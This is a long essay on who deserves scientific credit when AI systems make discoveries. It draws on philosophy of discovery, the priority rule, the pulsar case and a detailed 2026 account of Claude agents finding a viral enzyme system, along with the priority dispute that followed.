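# Who deserves credit when an AI system makes a scientific discovery with human-built tools and data

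## What discovery, credit and authorship mean, and what an AI research system is made of

Who deserves credit when an AI system produces a new scientific finding from data, software and earlier results that people supplied: the system, the scientists who ran it, or the much larger group whose work it drew on? The question became practical as AI systems began to produce protein structures, mathematical constructions and biological findings that their makers announced as discoveries. Part of the question is older than AI, because historians and philosophers have long disagreed about what a discovery is and whether one person ever makes one alone.

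A scientific discovery is a finding that is new to the relevant community, correct or well supported, and significant enough, in that community's judgement, to report. Philosophers have proposed stricter tests, including one by Robert Hudson that Duerr and Mills describe in *The Change-Driver Account of Scientific Discovery*. Under Hudson's test, a discoverer must describe the object well enough to identify it again, demonstrate that something fits the description, be first within some community, and be right. The test does not require anyone to acknowledge the finding, which matters in a dispute about credit because people cannot praise a result they have not read.

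### The stages of a discovery

People also use "discovery" for different amounts of the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* gives its narrowest meaning as the moment of having a new insight and its broadest as successful science as a whole. William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher of science, used a meaning between these two, with three elements: a "happy thought", the development of that thought into a general idea that binds the known facts together, and verification. Many twentieth-century philosophers treated verification as a separate subject.

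Whewell's list leaves out choosing what to work on, which has to happen before the happy thought. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) stress this step in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, using Herbert Simon's distinction between well-structured problems, which have clear goals and tests of success, and ill-structured ones, where the researcher must first work out what the problem is. Choosing the problem therefore comes before Whewell's three elements, which correspond roughly to noticing something, explaining it and checking it. A fifth stage, seeing why the finding matters, should be listed separately because it can come later and to someone other than the person who first noticed it.

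Different people often carry out different stages. In late 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student monitoring a new radio telescope, noticed bursts that recurred at a fixed interval from one patch of sky. She did not know what they were and gathered more data. Antony Hewish and others then worked out that the source was a new kind of object, the pulsar. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, have no doubt that Bell Burnell discovered the pulsar, although the Nobel Prize went to Hewish, not her.

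### Who discovered oxygen?

Even when every candidate is human, the question "who discovered it, and when?" may have no single answer. Thomas Kuhn's *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* (1962), a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, makes the best-known argument for this, using the discovery of oxygen in the 1770s. Carl Scheele, a Swedish apothecary, was the first claimant to prepare a fairly pure sample of oxygen, but he published only after others had announced the gas. Joseph Priestley, an English clergyman and chemist, collected the gas that red oxide of mercury gives off when heated. He took it for nitrous oxide in 1774, and in 1775 for common air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, the substance that chemists of the time believed burning bodies released. Antoine Lavoisier, possibly following a hint from Priestley, reported in early 1775 that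 the gas was a purer form of air. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, a conclusion Priestley never accepted.

Each of these claims has a problem. If holding an impure sample made Priestley the discoverer of oxygen, then everyone who ever bottled air discovered it too. Lavoisier's claim rests on his having said what the gas was, but in 1777 he was still partly wrong. He thought oxygen gas formed when a "principle of acidity" united with caloric, the supposed matter of heat. Chemists kept the principle of acidity until after 1810 and caloric until the 1860s, by which time oxygen had long been a standard substance. Kuhn argued that discovering a new sort of thing means recognising both that it exists and what it is, and that this takes time. He was willing to say that nobody had discovered oxygen before 1774 and that somebody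 had by 1777 or shortly after, but he thought any more precise date was arbitrary.

Inherited methods contributed to the delay. Priestley and Lavoisier both used a test from earlier chemists that worked well for the gases those chemists knew. They shook two volumes of their gas with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measured what was left. Common air left about one volume, and the new gas did too, so both men identified it as air. Much later, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found almost nothing left over.

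Kuhn accepted that his conclusion has exceptions, because when scientists already have the concepts they need, they can recognise at once both that something exists and what it is. Chemists who looked for elements to fill gaps in the periodic table were in roughly that position. Duerr and Mills accept that real discoveries are drawn out and complicated, but argue that Kuhn's scepticism about naming a discoverer depends on his thesis of incommensurability. This thesis holds that rival theories give their terms such different meanings that nobody can properly compare claims across them. Without it, historians can still assign credit if they say carefully what the credit is for.

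Duerr and Mills use the expanding universe as their own example. In 2018 the International Astronomical Union voted to rename the Hubble law, which relates the distance of galaxies to the reddening of their light, the Hubble–Lemaître law. Duerr and Mills would instead credit the relation itself to Slipher, Hubble and Humason, and its interpretation as expansion to Lemaître. They regard the establishment of the Big Bang model in the 1950s or 1960s as an achievement of the whole community. Splitting the finding this way looks more useful than declaring the question unanswerable, and it also applies to AI. A predicted protein structure is one of Kuhn's easy cases, since biologists knew beforehand what an answer would look like. Credit is still hard to assign because so many people contributed to the answer.

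### What credit is not

Credit is recognition that a contributor deserves some of the praise for a finding. It is easy to confuse with several other things.

Causal contribution is much wider. In 1974, farmers digging a well struck the first fragments of China's Terracotta Army, which led to the excavation, but Duede and Friedman do not count the farmers' find as a scientific discovery. Authorship is a place on a paper's byline, which Bell Burnell had on the 1968 pulsar paper without sharing the prize. Ownership is a legal right. A drug company may hold the patent on a molecule that everyone in the field credits to one of its chemists. Accountability means being answerable for errors and able to respond to questions and sanctions, as when the head of a laboratory has to retract a paper over a mistake in a student's experiment.

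Arguments about AI often fail to distinguish between discovery, credit and authorship. If an AI system cannot answer for its errors, that is a reason to keep it off the byline, but it does not settle whether the system discovered anything. Duede and Friedman separate these questions, holding that AI systems can make discoveries but denying that this makes them scientists or candidates for prizes.

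### The priority convention

Scientists have traditionally credited one another by priority, which means that credit goes to whoever reports a finding first. In 1957, the sociologist Robert Merton tried to explain why otherwise reserved scientists fight so bitterly over priority. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) recounts his view that scientists regard a finding as a kind of intellectual property. He thought that because they give the finding away by publishing it, recognition is about the only property right they keep, and a rival's claim to it feels like theft.

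The philosopher Michael Strevens describes the priority rule as having two parts. Scientists are rewarded only for what they achieve, regardless of effort or talent, and only the first discovery of a fact or procedure counts as an achievement. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) defends this apparently harsh arrangement by its effect on which research people choose to pursue. A second team that reaches the same result brings society little extra benefit, and rewarding only the first team also gives researchers a reason to try different methods. Suppose nine people are pursuing a method with a 60 per cent chance of success, and each has an equal chance of the credit. If the odds of success stay the same, a tenth who joins them can expect about 6 per cent of the prize, and would do better working alone on a rival method with a 20 per cent chance.

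Applied strictly, the convention gives no credit to people who maintain a database, write an analysis package or spend years on measurements that someone else turns into a finding, unless that work itself counts as a first. AI systems depend most heavily on these contributions.

Scientists do not always credit whoever published first. James Sakoda published computer models of residential segregation before Thomas Schelling did, and Schelling's model is a special case of one of Sakoda's, but social scientists know it as the Schelling model. Rubin and Schneider trace such outcomes to the way prestige builds up. Credit comes from individual scientists rather than a central body. They name the person they happen to associate with an idea, usually in good faith, and well-connected scientists benefit.

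Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much credit scientists lose by publishing second. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers usually deposit a structure there two to six months before the archive releases it, so Hill and Stein could identify 1,611 races in which separate teams had finished the same molecule without seeing each other's work. The losing paper received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winner, or 44 per cent of the pair's total, which is far from winner-take-all. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one took 65 per cent of the citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one took 46 per cent. Citations are only a proxy for credit, and other fields may differ because most questions in structural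 biology have one right answer. Still, scientists in at least one field already divide credit for a single finding, and reputation affects how they divide it.

### Three kinds of AI research system

"AI" in a headline about a discovery can refer to programs that work in very different ways, and the division of labour between people and machine depends on the program.

A predictor is a program that learns from a scientific archive. Its developers collect many cases with known answers, such as protein sequences paired with measured structures, and a training procedure adjusts the program's numerical settings until its outputs come close to those answers. The program can then predict answers for cases nobody has measured. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is the standard example. The developers decide in advance what kind of answer a predictor gives, and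 its users choose which cases to run.

A search program with an automatic checker generates many candidate solutions and keeps those that score well. Duede and Friedman describe in detail how one such program, Google DeepMind's FunSearch, was applied to the online bin-packing problem. Items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next one appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. One standard rule puts each item in the first bin with room, and another puts it in the bin where it fits most tightly. The researchers wrote a program with a gap for the packing rule. A language model, which its developers had trained further on computer code but not specifically on mathematics, wrote candidate rules to fill the gap. An evaluator, also written by the researchers, ran each candidate, rejected invalid packings and scored the rest by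 the number of bins used. High-scoring rules went into a database, and the program prompted the model with samples of them to write better ones.

After roughly a million rounds, the search produced a rule that nobody had considered before. The rule lowers the score of the tightest-fitting bin by the fourth power of the space that would be left over, so it tends to avoid small gaps that no later item could fill. The language model wrote the rule, while people chose the problem, decided what would count as better and built the test.

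An automatic search can also find something that people cannot yet explain. The physicist Mario Krenn has used AI programs to search for new designs for quantum-physics experiments, and researchers have since built several of them. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that people usually need weeks to understand why such a design works.

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by running software, searching sources and acting on the results. The model itself only takes in and produces text. A harness, made of human-written software and instructions, gives the agent its tools, memory and working procedure. The harness sends the model a task and a description of the tools. The model replies with a request, for example to search a gene database or run a statistical script. The harness carries out the request and adds the output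 to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the model reports a result or the budget runs out. Several agents may divide the work. The Claude agents that found an enzyme system in 2026 worked this way.

Agents can take part in more of the five stages than a predictor can, because the same agent may notice an oddity, propose an explanation and test it. Ting and colleagues see choosing the problem as the main shortfall, and write that experienced researchers find AI often does this badly. Their essay came from a workshop in December 2025 and contains no measurements, so it is weak evidence about later systems.

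Whatever the kind of system, people have supplied work at six layers:

| Layer | Predictor | Search program with checker | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Measured answers from a scientific archive | Text and computer code | Text, code and scientific papers |
| Databases | Records of related cases | Benchmark problems | Literature and data archives that the agent searches |
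| Software tools | Numerical libraries | The programming language that runs each candidate | Analysis packages and search tools |
| Harness | Code that prepares inputs and formats outputs | The program with the gap, and the loop around it | Instructions, memory and connections to tools |
| Problem choice | What to predict, and for which cases | The problem and the measure of success | The task, or at least the field |
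| Checking | Comparison with experiment | The scoring code, then people who study the winning rule | Reanalysis and laboratory tests |

The provenance of a finding, meaning the record of where its data, ideas and steps came from, is likely to be most complete for material the system looked up and least complete for material it learned from in training. When an agent retrieves a database record, the harness can log the retrieval, and anyone can then look up who deposited the record. Training leaves no comparable log because it spreads each document's influence across a very large number of numerical settings.

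There are three views on who should get the credit. The distributed-credit view is that credit for a discovery made with AI belongs to the whole group that contributed to it, including those who built the tools and produced the data. The inclusive version of this view counts the AI system as a contributor, while the exclusive version divides all the credit among people. The AI-discoverer view, which Duede and Friedman defend, is that an AI system can itself make a discovery even though it depends on human work. The instrument view is that AI systems are instruments, like microscopes, and only the people using them make discoveries.

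## Who did what when Claude agents found an enzyme system in 2026

On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that agents running its model, Claude, had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Claude discovered the system autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the result a "Claude-led discovery". Within days a biologist in Copenhagen replied that his team had already found the same thing. The case is a useful test of competing views on credit because Anthropic kept transcripts of the agents' work and described the search step by step.

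### The enzyme and its neighbours

Cells normally copy DNA into RNA and use the RNA to make proteins. A reverse transcriptase instead copies RNA into DNA. Laboratories use these enzymes to make DNA copies of RNA and, more recently, to edit genomes. Bacteria have many kinds, some of which defend them against viruses. *Defense-associated reverse transcriptases define an emerging class of noncanonical DNA-writing systems* (Tong, 2026) describes defensive enzymes that assemble new genes, produce random single strands of DNA or write long runs of a single DNA letter.

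In bacteria, the gene for a reverse transcriptase often sits beside a gene for a partner protein and stretches of DNA that the cell copies into RNA but doesn't use to make protein. So biologists who find an unusual reverse transcriptase have good reason to look at the DNA on either side of its gene.

The system Anthropic announced, which it named ART (array-associated reverse transcriptases), has three parts. The first is a reverse transcriptase from a jumbo phage, a bacteria-infecting virus with an unusually large genome. The second is a partner gene, next to the reverse transcriptase gene, for a protein of unknown function. The third is a long array of DNA in which a unit of about 200 letters repeats at regular intervals.

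The array attracted attention because it looks like part of CRISPR, the bacterial immune system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, short guide sequences sit between the repeats. The bacterium copies these guides into RNA, and each piece of RNA leads a cutting enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. According to Anthropic, ART's features had previously turned up together in only a handful of systems, all of them programmable, meaning that researchers can direct them to a chosen target. So far, ART is known to resemble those systems only in its layout.

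### From one prompt to 20 reports

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at Anthropic explain why they used agents. Metagenomic databases, which hold DNA sequences read directly from samples such as soil or seawater, contain billions of protein sequences and double in size every four years. Biologists usually search them with a pipeline, a series of programs that takes the components of a known system, retrieves their relatives and sorts the results by a fixed list of features. A pipeline misses any unusual feature that is not on its list. An expert reading the sequences might notice it, but experts cannot read billions of them. Yoon and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could do some of that reading.

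They chose reverse transcriptases as the test case. The search began with one prompt asking Claude to look through large amounts of DNA data for new reverse transcriptases that deserved attention. About 950 agents then worked in parallel for 21 hours. Each was a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running Claude as an agent. The survey covered 1.9 billion clusters of similar protein sequences.

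According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and narrowed these to 20, which they wrote up as reports for people to read. About one enzyme in 10,000 therefore ended up in a report. Zhang Mengran's *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026), an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the search used about 210 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. That comes to about 220,000 tokens per agent, roughly the length of a long novel.

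One agent found the repeats while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual phage enzyme. In a passage that Anthropic published in part, the agent then called the DNA "spectacular" and said it could see a tandem repeat array, meaning copies of a unit one after another, "by eye". It went on to compare the enzyme with known families, count the repeats and search the scientific literature before submitting the system for human review. A careful biologist would make similar checks before calling something new, though a literature search cannot find unpublished work.

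The table shows who carried out each step and what they relied on.

| Step | Who or what did it | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and depositing DNA sequences | Biologists who contributed to public databases | Years of sampling and sequencing |
| Identifying the enzyme itself | Earlier studies | Sequence databases |
| Choosing the enzyme family and writing the prompt | Anthropic's scientists | Earlier research on reverse transcriptases |
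| Giving about 950 agents access to data and software | The harness, which people wrote | Existing analysis tools |
| Gathering 200,000 enzymes and selecting 3,500 systems | Agents | Databases and the harness |
| Narrowing the list to 20 and writing reports | Agents | The agents' earlier results |
| Noticing the repeat array and partner gene | Agents | Raw DNA from the databases |
| Checking whether the system was new | Agents, then human reviewers | Published papers and known enzyme families |
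| Measuring the RNA made from the array | Human experimenters | A phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria |
| Working out what ART does | Nobody yet | |

According to Recul, Anthropic holds that people contributed only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work. But people also used their judgement between those steps. They reviewed the agents' reports, and presumably somebody at Anthropic chose ART from 20 candidates to study in the laboratory.

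The steps that the table assigns to agents may also depend heavily on human engineering. In a 2026 article on Anthropic's website, Luebbert describes testing several AI agents on a different task, retrieving sets of sequences from NCBI Virus, a public database that virologists use. Their average accuracy over 120 requests ranged from 16.9 to 91.3 per cent. Luebbert's team then gave them gget virus, a retrieval program it had written with researchers at the organisation that runs the database. With this program, every agent scored above 90 per cent, and the best reached 99.7 per cent. The weaker agents' success therefore depended largely on the program. Luebbert expects such tools to matter less as models improve, so the result does not show how much the ART search depended on its harness.

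### Who noticed the repeats

Yoon and colleagues rely first on session transcripts of what the agents wrote and did to support the claim that Claude itself found the pattern. In the transcripts, Claude picked out the ART family by examining the DNA directly and recognising that the repeats were atypical, without needing a pipeline to flag the array first.

Yoon and colleagues also examined the internal workings of Mythos 5, the version of Claude they studied. A language model processes text as large sets of numbers, and researchers can search those numbers for patterns that respond to particular kinds of content. Yoon and colleagues found patterns that respond to repeated DNA, and they attribute the agent's behaviour to them. This analysis is a useful supplement to the transcripts because a model's written remarks do not always accurately reflect how it reached a result.

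Together, the two kinds of evidence make a good case that an agent was the first to pick out the array during this search. They are weaker evidence of where that ability came from. Repeats are common in DNA, so a general sensitivity to them explains how the agent noticed the array but not how it judged this one unusual. That judgement depended on knowledge of other enzyme systems, which the model could have acquired in training or looked up during the search. Anthropic wrote that a single team handles everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments. The group that set the task was therefore also responsible for teaching the model biology, which the search transcripts do not cover.

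### What the laboratory tests showed

Human scientists did all the laboratory work, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) notes from Anthropic's own account. They examined what happens to the array when a *Staphylococcus* phage infects bacteria. The infected cells produced large amounts of RNA from the array, and this RNA appeared as separate short molecules. Yoon and colleagues think the reverse transcriptase may work with this whole set of RNAs.

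The repeats probably have a function, given the large amounts of RNA and its distinct pieces. Recul's conclusion that they must be used for something goes slightly too far, since cells and viruses also make RNA that has no known purpose. The tests did not establish what the RNAs do, whether the enzyme uses them or what the partner protein is for. They also did not show any gene editing, as Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota pointed out to CNN. Anthropic said it still had to find the RNAs' targets and the partner protein's role before anyone could know whether ART would make a useful tool.

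Nobody has yet established as much about ART as Feng Zhang's laboratory has about a system called TIGR-Tas. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, and his team searched sequence databases and used a language model trained on proteins to group what they found. One group stood out because its genes contained regularly spaced repeats like those in CRISPR. The team identified more than 20,000 of these proteins, mostly in viruses that infect bacteria, and worked out that the repeat arrays encode RNA guides.

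### Is finding the pattern the easy part?

The CRISPR biologist Lucas Harrington made the most widely shared objection, writing on X that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery comes from working out what the system does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed his post.

In MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), James O'Donnell builds on this objection by comparing the search to leafing through a library of millions of DNA sequences. A reader might first find a strange sequence that codes for an interesting enzyme, then work out what the enzyme does, and finally learn to make it do something useful. The agents completed only part of the first step, because biologists already knew the enzyme and the agents found just the pattern around it. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's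 Claim* (2026), a summary of the article, reports its conclusion that the agents did helpful laboratory "grunt work" but did not make a discovery.

CRISPR's history gives some support to both sides. Biologists reported its repeats in 1987, but experiments didn't show that they belonged to an immune system until 2007. Most of CRISPR's importance became clear through the later work, which fits Harrington's argument. Anthropic used the same history to make the opposite point, that important discoveries often begin when a scientist notices something odd.

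Harrington is probably right about where most of the work lies, but noticing an unexplained pattern could still be a discovery. Duede and Friedman credit Bell Burnell with discovering the pulsar, although she did not know what she had detected. If her detection counts as a discovery, ART's unknown function does not by itself disqualify it. ART is a weaker case, however, because the bursts she detected came from a kind of object astronomers had never observed, while ART is a new arrangement around an enzyme biologists had already catalogued. Its importance also depends on what it turns out to do.

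A trained biologist might spot the repeats in this stretch of DNA at once, but would first have to look there. The agents' main advantage was that they could examine thousands of candidates in less than a day. Anthropic estimated that, if the method scales up, it could reduce weeks or months of expert analysis to hours. Biologists have also written programs that search genomes for repeats, so people could have designed an ordinary pipeline to catch an array like this one. Unlike such a pipeline, the agents didn't need anyone to tell them beforehand to look for repeats.

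### How much did the experts contribute?

Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, puts more emphasis on the people working with the agents. Recul quotes him describing such systems as "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". He also noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

The authors' expertise clearly mattered to the choice of enzyme family, the laboratory tests and the interpretation of the results. A less experienced team might have sent the agents to look at something less promising or failed to see why ART was worth testing. But choosing a promising place to search is different from finding the array, and if the transcripts are complete, nobody pointed the agent to it. To measure how much the experts contributed to the search itself, someone would have to give the same agents to people without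 that background and compare the results.

Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed by the agents' part. He thinks something has changed, because an agent took a broad instruction and judged for itself what mattered in the data. But like Harrington, he thinks most of the work comes after finding an interesting pattern, in turning it into useful knowledge.

Feng Zhang called the work "genuinely intriguing" and said it deserved further investigation. According to Zhang Mengran, Feng Zhang reviewed the material and described it as an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery. His opinion carries some weight because his laboratory has worked on TIGR-Tas. His description is more modest than Anthropic's, since an agent can contribute to a discovery without being the discoverer.

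### Mario Rodríguez Mestre's claim

Mario Rodríguez Mestre disputes that the pattern was new. He used Claude extensively while completing his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, and he had already published in this field. *UG/Abi*, which he wrote with Gao, Feng Zhang and other colleagues, described a diverse family of bacterial reverse transcriptases, many of them involved in defence against viruses.

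Mestre told CNN that his unpublished doctoral work describes the same viral patterns as Anthropic's paper. "It is essentially the same finding," he said, rejecting the idea that the two groups had simply studied similar proteins. His team had been working on these structures since 2022, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026).

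Mestre had also kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. After the announcement, he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with the model. Anthropic denied this when the question arose in September, though it did not answer CNN's later request for comment. Mestre said he would stop using Claude anyway.

Mestre does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and he says he cannot demonstrate that it did, though some retellings make his accusation sound stronger. He thinks it more likely that the search drew on far more existing scientific knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. His claim that he found the pattern first could be true even if his suspicion about how Anthropic found it is wrong, and vice versa.

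The similarity of the findings is weak evidence that Mestre's work reached Anthropic. Both groups were studying the same enzymes, and anyone who examined the right part of a public sequence could have seen the repeats. Independent teams often reach the same result at about the same time, as Hill and Stein found in structural biology. A distinctive detail that appeared in both Mestre's files and Anthropic's paper, but in no public source, would be much stronger evidence. The transcripts could show whether an agent looked up any of his work during the search, but they could not rule out an influence through training, which is harder to trace.

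As of mid-October, outsiders could not compare the two bodies of work because Mestre had not published his. The priority convention therefore favors Anthropic, which announced the result in September and posted its paper on bioRxiv, a website where biologists share papers before journal publication, on 11 October. If discovery does not require publication, Mestre could still have a good claim to have discovered ART, though without priority, provided dated files show that he had correctly described the array and its partner gene before the agents ran.

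### What "autonomous discovery" means here

Anthropic describes the AI's role more strongly in some places than in others. The paper's title credits "autonomous AI agents" with the discovery, while the abstract makes the more cautious claim that language models can "initiate biological discoveries". The byline lists six people and no AI system. In its announcement, Anthropic says its longer-term aim is for agents to "collaborate with humans in every step of the process", which is hard to reconcile with calling the present result autonomous. The company has kept the stronger wording despite the criticism. The announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), last modified on 28 October, still credits Claude with the discovery under "only high-level direction".

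O'Donnell objects more broadly that AI companies insist their systems make discoveries themselves, when they could present them as tools like microscopes. Some scientists think this misrepresents research, in which new knowledge usually comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools. MIT Technology Review nevertheless accepts that narrowing down a huge list of candidates is valuable, and calls for a clearer standard for what counts as a discovery.

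"Autonomous" fairly describes the 21 hours between the prompt and the reports, when the agents chose which candidates to pursue and one of them noticed a pattern that nobody had told it to look for. It describes the whole project much less well, because people chose the enzyme family, built the databases and tools, and did the experiments. It would be more accurate to say "Claude agents found an unexplained repeat array during a search that Anthropic's scientists designed" than "Claude autonomously discovered a novel enzyme system".

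This wording leaves open whether finding the array is enough to make Claude a discoverer. Someone who regards AI as an instrument and someone who thinks an AI system can discover things could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about that. If Mestre publishes his files and they show that he found the array earlier, Anthropic could no longer claim that Claude was the first to notice it. It could still claim that an agent noticed the array without being told where to look, unless the model had learned about it from him.

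## The case that credit belongs to the many people behind the system

People carried out more than half of the steps that led to ART, the enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026. Many of them had no idea they were helping, such as the biologists who had deposited DNA sequences years earlier. Supporters of the distributed-credit view reason from facts like these to a conclusion about credit. Their argument has three premises:

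1. The finding depended on the work of many people.
2. Credit for a finding should follow contribution to it.
3. Naming the AI system as the discoverer hides those people.

They conclude that the credit belongs to the whole group.

*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) points out that a researcher who uses AI draws on the material the model learned from and on decisions about what to include in it. Engineers who may never have dealt with the researcher made those decisions. Few people would dispute this first premise.

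The second premise is harder to apply, because a finding can depend on someone's work without that person having contributed to it. Every finding depends, for example, on whoever taught the scientists to read. The argument therefore needs a way to distinguish contributions from background conditions, and most of the difficulty with the distributed-credit view is in finding one.

Even if all three premises are true, they support only the inclusive version of the view. The Claude agent that noticed ART's repeats contributed to the finding, so by the second premise it should get some of the credit. The third premise doesn't exclude the agent, because the problem it describes comes from naming the system alone. A sentence that credited Claude agents, Anthropic's six authors and the laboratories that deposited the sequences would hide very few people. The exclusive version needs a fourth premise,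 that a machine cannot hold credit. Whether that premise is true is a central question for the instrument view.

### Headlines that name only the machine

Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, defend the third premise. They argue that headlines of the form "AI scientist discovers X" credit only the algorithm and leave out the people who curated the data, ran the validation experiments, maintained the infrastructure and knew the field. They compare such headlines to stories of lone genius, which have often left out technicians, assistants and women. Their example is Rosalind Franklin, whose work helped determine the structure of DNA.

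Channing and Ghosh, who both work at the AI company Hugging Face, also worry that headlines that leave out data work make it even more undervalued. A good dataset can support research for decades, while slightly better models soon replace most models, yet universities give little weight to data work when they hire and promote people. The worry seems plausible, but by their own account the research system generally undervalues data work, so more careful headlines would not fix the problem. The comparison with Franklin is also imperfect because a machine cannot take a curator's job or prize, although the company that owns the machine does gain from the publicity.

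*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes a loss of credit that is hard to repair. Since the rise of citation indexes, scientific rewards have depended on readers being able to trace an idea back through the papers that used it. When a model trained on those papers produces the idea without a reference, readers can no longer trace it, and even a scientist who wants to give credit may not know whom to name.

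### Jocelyn Bell Burnell and the pulsar

Scientists failed to credit everyone involved in their discoveries long before they had AI. In *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* (1979), Bell Burnell describes who did what in the discovery of the pulsar. Antony Hewish, her supervisor, designed the radio telescope to find quasars, which are very bright, distant objects. About five people built it over two years, with help from students who spent a summer swinging sledgehammers. Bell Burnell then ran the telescope and read the 96 feet of chart paper it produced each day by eye. The team had decided not to use a computer at first, partly because it was hard to program one to distinguish different kinds of signal.

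After six or eight weeks, Bell Burnell noticed some "scruff" on the charts that looked like neither a quasar nor ordinary interference, and remembered seeing it before from the same patch of sky. She tried for weeks to record it in more detail before she caught a series of pulses one and a third seconds apart. Hewish first thought they must be man-made, then showed from earlier recordings that the source crossed the sky in time with the stars. Two colleagues, Scott and Collins, picked up the pulses with a second telescope, which ruled out a fault in the first. John Pilkington showed that the source lay outside the solar system but inside the galaxy. Just before Christmas, Bell Burnell found a second source in another part of the sky, which made a message from another civilisation very unlikely.

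Hewish and another radio astronomer, Martin Ryle, shared the 1974 Nobel Prize in Physics. The Marginalian (2016) quotes the official reason for Hewish's share, his "decisive role in the discovery of pulsars". The astronomers Fred Hoyle, Thomas Gold and Jeremiah Ostriker argued that Bell Burnell should have shared the prize, according to daviddarling.info's *Bell Burnell*. Physics Today's *Q&A* (2019) reports that some of her contemporaries called it the "No-Bell prize". Bell Burnell did not object. She thought disputes between supervisors and students were probably impossible to resolve, and that Nobel Prizes should go to research students only in very exceptional cases. She also argued that a supervisor takes the blame when a project fails and so should benefit when it succeeds.

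Her last argument conflicts with the second premise, because it bases credit on responsibility rather than contribution. Applied to AI, it would credit the people who would have had to answer for a mistake, which would support the exclusive version without any claim about what machines are. But the argument would also deny credit to almost every doctoral student, which few scientists would accept today. The 1993 Nobel Prize for discovering the first binary pulsar, a pulsar in orbit with another star, went to both the student and the supervisor.

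The case shows how easily someone who did essential work can be overlooked when a prize is awarded. It is weaker support for spreading credit widely, because Hoyle, Gold and Ostriker wanted to add one person to a short list. Someone can agree with them and still think that a discovery has one or two discoverers.

The example is also awkward for people who want to share all the credit among humans. *Who wins the science prize when AI makes the discovery?*, published in The Hindu in February 2026, invites readers to imagine an AI system in Bell Burnell's place. If she deserved credit for picking an odd signal out of miles of chart paper, the agent that picked an odd array out of raw DNA did something similar, and Anthropic's scientists were in roughly Hewish's position. Leaving her out wronged her, while nobody has shown that leaving out a language model wrongs anyone. That difference matters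 for fairness, but the agent still noticed the array.

### Clark and Khosrowi's collective-centred account

Clark and Khosrowi gave the most detailed philosophical version of the distributed-credit view in *Decentring the discoverer* (2022), four years before the ART search. They argue against what they call agent-centred accounts of discovery. Such accounts classify each person as either a discoverer or not, and look for one scientist or small team who did all the work, or the important part of it, and whose special abilities explain the success.

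Clark and Khosrowi try to apply this to AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein structures, and find that every way of doing so fails. Calling AlphaFold the discoverer leaves out the people who engineered it, and the program doesn't understand why anyone wants a protein's structure. Calling it a mere tool requires a test that separates tools from discoverers. The natural test is the ability to interpret results, but in a huge physics experiment, that would class the scientists who produced the results as tools and only the leaders who pulled those results together as discoverers. Calling both AlphaFold and its makers discoverers treats very different contributions as equal, and still gives no reason to exclude the computer AlphaFold runs on.

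Clark and Khosrowi develop the point about tools by imagining a research assistant, Eric, who knows no biochemistry. He follows written instructions to calculate protein structures by hand, faster and more accurately than anyone else on the team could. It seems wrong to call Eric the key discoverer, and equally wrong to treat him as a tool like a pencil. They conclude that contributions come in degrees, and that Eric and AlphaFold should be judged by the same standard.

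Agent-centred accounts also fit human discoveries badly. Alexander Fleming is famous for discovering penicillin in 1928, but a British physiologist had seen almost 60 years earlier that bacteria did not grow near the same kind of mould. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and others later worked out how to purify the drug.

In the collective-centred account, the group as a whole makes the discovery, and its members get credit according to the nature and significance of what they did. Clark and Khosrowi list six properties that affect a contributor's share of the credit. The right-hand column of the table applies them to ART.

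| Property | What strengthens a claim to credit | In the ART search |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The finding would have been different without the contribution | Strong for the agent that noticed the array and for whoever sequenced the virus |
| Redundancy | Nothing else available could easily have filled the role | Weaker for the agents, if an ordinary repeat-finding program would have caught the array |
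| Time and effort | The work was long or costly, even if it was routine | Years of sampling and sequencing, against 21 hours for about 950 agents |
| Directness | The work was aimed at this finding, not at research in general | Strong for the agents and the experimenters, weak for people who maintain databases |
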